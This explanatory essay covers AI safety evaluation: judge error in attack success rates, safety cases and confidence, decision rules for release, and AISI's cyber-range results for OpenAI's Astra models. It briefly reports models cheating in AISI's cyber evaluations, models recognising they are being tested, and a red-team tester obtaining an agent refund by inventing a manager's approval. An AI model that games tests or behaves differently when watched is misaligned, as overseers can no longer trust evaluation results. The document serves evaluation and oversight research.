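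Errors in test settings can also go unnoticed. Gray Swan discovered that its earlier tests of Claude 5 models "without thinking" (without written reasoning before the answer) had left thinking on.

### What the rates can track

Success rates are more useful for following progress under a fixed protocol. If the judge's error rates t and f are the same for two systems with true success rates a₁ and a₂, the reported rates differ by

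(t − f) × (a₁ − a₂)

As long as the judge marks real successes as successes more often than it marks failures as successes, the system with the higher true success rate also has the higher reported rate on average. The judge's errors only shrink the difference. If the judge marks 90% of real successes (t) and 30% of failures (f) as successes, a fall in the true rate from 50% to 40% appears as a fall from 60% to 54%.

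Beyer and colleagues offer a similar defence alongside their criticisms. Small, noisy tests can still reveal large effects, and they let researchers with little computing power try many ideas. Image generation advanced quickly even though its standard measures often disagreed with human judgement. Automated judges are imperfect, but no other method can assess millions of responses.

The July system card compares Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 using the same attacker, scenarios and number of attempts. The share of successful attacks fell from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5 in coding, and from 31.5% to 3.70% in web browsing. In the web browsing test, a program checked whether each attack had worked, which avoids having to judge free text. Such large drops are strong evidence that Opus 5 resists these attacks better, whatever the exact risk in use.

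The same judge can still have different error rates on different models. Beyer and colleagues cite evidence that judges produce more false positives on models with circuit breakers, a defence that can turn harmful answers into garbled text. They recommend checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence. A fixed attacker also becomes less informative as models improve against it, so testers need to replace it occasionally and rerun the older models, as Anthropic did in September.

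Detailed records would make many of these comparisons possible later. Anyone could use the outcome of every attempt to calculate the success rate for one, 15 or 200 attempts, and could apply a different judge to the recorded responses. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough.

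## How the three kinds of evidence enter release decisions

Someone deciding whether to release an AI system needs results, such as an attack success rate or a bound on the failure rate, and reasons to think those results support a conclusion about the system as a whole. A safety case sets out those reasons. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other fields, including car-making and healthcare, later adopted them.

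### Claims, arguments and doubts

A safety case has a top claim, an argument that breaks it into smaller claims, and evidence for each smaller claim. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine part of the case if correct.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a case whose top claim is that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This rests on two smaller claims, that even without safeguards the system would not help attackers who use conventional methods, and that it poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. This is an inability argument, which holds that the system cannot do the harm, rather than a control argument, which accepts that it could but holds that safeguards prevent it.

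The four kinds of result belong in different parts of a safety case. Suppose a shop wants to release a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. The top claim in its safety case is that unauthorised refunds will not cause unacceptable losses.

| Result | Place in the safety case | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis: conversation length strongly affects unauthorised refunds, and the customer's language hardly does | Supports the test plan, which varies length and keeps language fixed | The analysis left out some languages that customers use |
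| Rate bound: no unauthorised refund in 3,000 conversations sampled from past traffic | Supports the claim that ordinary customers cause one in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations | Customers may treat the new agent differently |
| Found failure: a tester got a refund by inventing a manager's approval | Defeats the claim that no customer can get an unauthorised refund | The tester misread the refund policy |
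| Clean search: after a repair, a search that usually breaks agents with similar flaws finds nothing | Supports the claim that fraudsters will rarely succeed | The search misses other kinds of flaw |

The sensitivity result supports the claim that the other tests covered the right cases, but it does not directly support any claim about losses. Supporting the top claim requires the rate bound, the clean search, and an estimate of how many customers are fraudsters and how much each could take.

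The shop can respond to the failure by repairing the agent and testing it again, or by weakening the claim. It could also program the payment software to reject any refund above $50. This would limit the loss per refund whatever the agent does, and passing any number of tests could not establish such a limit.

### Confidence in the whole argument

A safety case can be doubtful even when each part looks convincing. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of the cyber case with seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components are independent, confidence in the fragment is the product of the seven confidences. With 95% confidence in each component, confidence in the fragment is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. Reaching 95% for the fragment would require about 99.3% confidence in each component.

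Adding the doubts gives almost the same requirement, since seven doubts of 0.7% total 4.9%. This method gives a valid lower limit on confidence even if the doubts are related. Barrett and colleagues think that developers would find 99.3% confidence very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future, and a full safety case has many more components.

Barrett and colleagues also tried to make the individual estimates reproducible by having language models play a panel of experts. A reproducible procedure can still give wrong answers, and models trained on similar text may share the same errors. The researchers themselves find numerical confidence hard to justify and value the exercise mainly because it exposes weak points in the case.

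Confidence in an argument is separate from any probability in the claim. Suppose a developer is 95% confident in an argument that a system fails at most once in 1,000 uses. If the argument is wrong, the system fails in 10% of uses. The expected failure rate is then up to

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.6%

Strengthening the claim to one failure in a million, with the same confidence in the argument, lowers this figure only to 0.5%. Beyond a certain point, a developer gains more by resolving doubts about the argument than by running more tests of the same kind.

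### The objection from assurance engineers

Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, usually start too late. In these cases, they say, a system counts as safe to release because its developer could not find problems with it. Aerospace engineers instead point to decisions throughout the design process that reduce the chance of harm, and tests are only one part of their evidence. Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to begin with development and continue until the system is retired.

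They also criticise the template that Barrett and colleagues use, which came from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), because it supports the claim about novel cyberattacks with evidence but no argument for why that evidence is enough.

The two papers differ on standards. Barrett and colleagues note that standards for cars and aircraft specify how much assurance each level of risk requires, whereas developers of frontier AI have to decide this for themselves. They recommend common guidelines for assessing confidence. Feakins and colleagues warn against turning safety arguments into fixed rules, because safety cases belong to a style of regulation that sets goals and lets companies argue that they have met them. A regulator can address both concerns by setting the required level of confidence and letting companies choose the form of the argument.

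The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raises a more basic objection. He thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk, collected throughout development. They accept that a badly made one can become "paper safety", a document that only confirms what its authors had already decided.

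Their criticism of late testing is sound, since tests that find nothing cannot rule out rare failures. The comparison with aircraft is weaker, because engineers can often predict how a change to a wing will affect its strength, while developers are much less able to predict how a change in training will affect a language model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. But it says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which partly answers the complaint about starting too late. Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

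### How strong the evidence has to be

Even a well-made safety case leaves some probability that the system is unsafe. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* derives a rule for when that probability is low enough. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Release has the lower expected cost when

P(unsafe) × L ≤ P(acceptable)

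Dividing both sides by L × P(acceptable) shows that the odds that the model is unsafe must be at most 1/L. These odds are the prior odds, meaning the odds before the test, multiplied by the factor by which the evidence changes them. The developer should therefore release only if

factor ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds)

If L is 100 and the prior odds that the model is unsafe are even, the evidence must cut those odds at least a hundredfold, to a probability of about 1% or less. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 clean independent tests if an unsafe model has a harm rate of 1%, and 92,097 if the rate is 0.01%, assuming that an acceptable model has half the harm rate of an unsafe one.

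The prior odds can matter more than the tests. The same formula with L = 100 gives:

| Probability that the model is unsafe, before testing | Clean tests needed at a 1% harm rate | At a 0.01% harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,351 | 136,038 |
| 50% | 915 | 92,097 |
| 10% | 478 | 48,156 |
| 1% | 2 | 201 |

A developer that is already 99% sure its model is acceptable needs only two clean tests in the easier case, so the rule is only as credible as the reasons for those prior odds.

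L has a weaker effect on the number of tests because it enters through a logarithm. At even odds, raising L from 100 to a million triples the number. L should fall as the harm rate falls, unless the rarer failures are correspondingly worse. If each failure does the same damage, mistakenly releasing a model that fails once in 10,000 uses does far less harm than releasing one that fails once in 100.

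The assumption that an acceptable model does half as much harm as an unsafe one also fits poorly with L = 100. If a needless delay counts as a loss of one unit, harm is proportional to the harm rate, and both models bring the same benefits, then the unsafe model does 202 units of harm and the acceptable one 101. The benefits are 102 units, so the acceptable model is barely worth releasing. If an acceptable model never does harm, the number of tests required falls to 459 when the unsafe model's harm rate is 1%, and to 46,050 when it is 0.01%.

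The same rule applies to a clean search. For L = 100 at even odds, three independent clean campaigns are enough if the search succeeds on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the success rate on acceptable models is 85% instead, twelve are needed.

### What the Astra documents claim

Recent documents on OpenAI's Astra models mainly concern capability, and their wording shows how the kind of claim can change as evidence accumulates. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

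In an early assessment, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" this level for Astra, because the tests so far had not supported an absence claim. This lack of evidence was enough to justify precautions, and the company expanded its tests of safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, said the company now believed that the model met the threshold. This is an existence claim, which needs positive evidence that the model has the capability.

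Some outside evidence came in December, when AISI published the results of Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

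| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

If the runs were independent, twelve successes in a row imply with 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds at least 78% of the time under the same conditions. Those conditions differed from ordinary use. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was responding to the attack. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network was small, had no real users and used no cloud services. An error in the network's configuration also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

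The test therefore shows that the model has a capability, but not how often its use would lead to harm. That rate also depends on how many people attempt an attack, how often the safeguards stop them, and how well real targets defend themselves. Zero Energy fixed all of these by design. If the public version refused every such request, this kind of misuse would cause no harm, even though the model succeeded in all 12 runs. Other test conditions may understate the danger. Zorz reports that AISI thinks a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

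According to Constantin, AISI said the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating. The results are most relevant to the second condition, about novel attacks on well-protected targets. Results from one simulated network cannot show that a model can break into many real systems.

Claims about capability also need a check on how the model succeeded. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that exploits a fault in the test may reach the goal without having the skill the test was meant to measure.

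The Zero Energy results seriously undermine any inability argument in a safety case for these two models. The case for release has to rest instead on evidence about safeguards, which this test deliberately left out. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risks" of a Critical model. That wording does not specify what failure rate would be low enough, or for which users and attackers.

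Statements about harm rates are also often incomplete. In nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the nine documents reported how far the trials depended on one another. When a harm is too rare for any feasible number of tests, Kaur wants developers to state that clean results cannot certify safety and to name the other evidence they rely on.

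### Tests that share a blind spot

A developer who cannot get strong enough evidence from one test may combine several, but this helps little if the tests miss the same flaws. Suppose an acceptable model has no failures, and each search campaign finds a failure in 90% of unsafe models. If the campaigns miss flaws independently, three that find no failures cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 1,000.

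Now suppose that 5% of unsafe models have only flaws that none of the campaigns can find, while each campaign still finds 90% overall. The chance that an unsafe model passes all three is then just over 5%, so the odds fall only about 20-fold. Further campaigns of the same kind cannot do better than that. When acceptable models always pass, the decision rule therefore sets a limit on blind spots:

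share of unsafe models that every test would miss ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds)

With L = 100 and even odds, this share can be at most 1%, well below the 5% in this example.

Tests that look different can share a blind spot. In the refund example, the sensitivity analysis, the random test and the search might all use a judge that reads the conversation but not the payment records. All three would then miss a refund that the agent issued without mentioning it. Tests may also use the same list of harmful requests, or the model may recognise that it is being tested each time.

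If two methods each have a permanent blind spot covering 5% of unsafe models, and the blind spots are independent, only 0.25% of unsafe models escape both. The limit rises from 20-fold with one method to 400-fold with two, so Barrett and colleagues suggest that several diverse arguments for one claim might make high confidence easier to reach. In the refund case, for instance, checking the payment records would cover the gap that the judge leaves.

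### Who chooses the tests and the threshold

A developer that sets L by the harm it would bear itself may reach a different decision from the one that is best for everyone. Suppose a wrong release harms society 100 times as much as a needless delay, but the developer bears all of the harm from a delay and only 1% of the harm from a wrong release. The developer's L is then 1. If the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe, the rule allows the developer to release it without any evidence, although the public would want evidence that cuts the odds of it being unsafe by a factor of 100.

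This is a strong reason for someone outside the company to set the threshold. The developer is harder to exclude from choosing the input distribution, because it has the best data on how people use its products. The developer could supply that data and propose the tests, while outsiders check whether the tests leave out important users or attackers. Barrett and colleagues recommend outside challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the safety case. Kaur wants developers to publish their sampling plans and decision criteria before testing, and wants independent bodies to keep some test material secret. Fixing the criteria in advance stops a developer from adjusting L or the prior odds after seeing the results.

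OpenAI makes these decisions largely in-house. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. These arrangements may change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting its safety rules.

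In November OpenAI also brought in four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover the scope of the work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Scope matters most for the evidence, because it determines which inputs and failures the assessors can examine. Assessors with a wide scope could show that the evidence for a release is too weak, but under the framework OpenAI's leaders would still decide whether to release.
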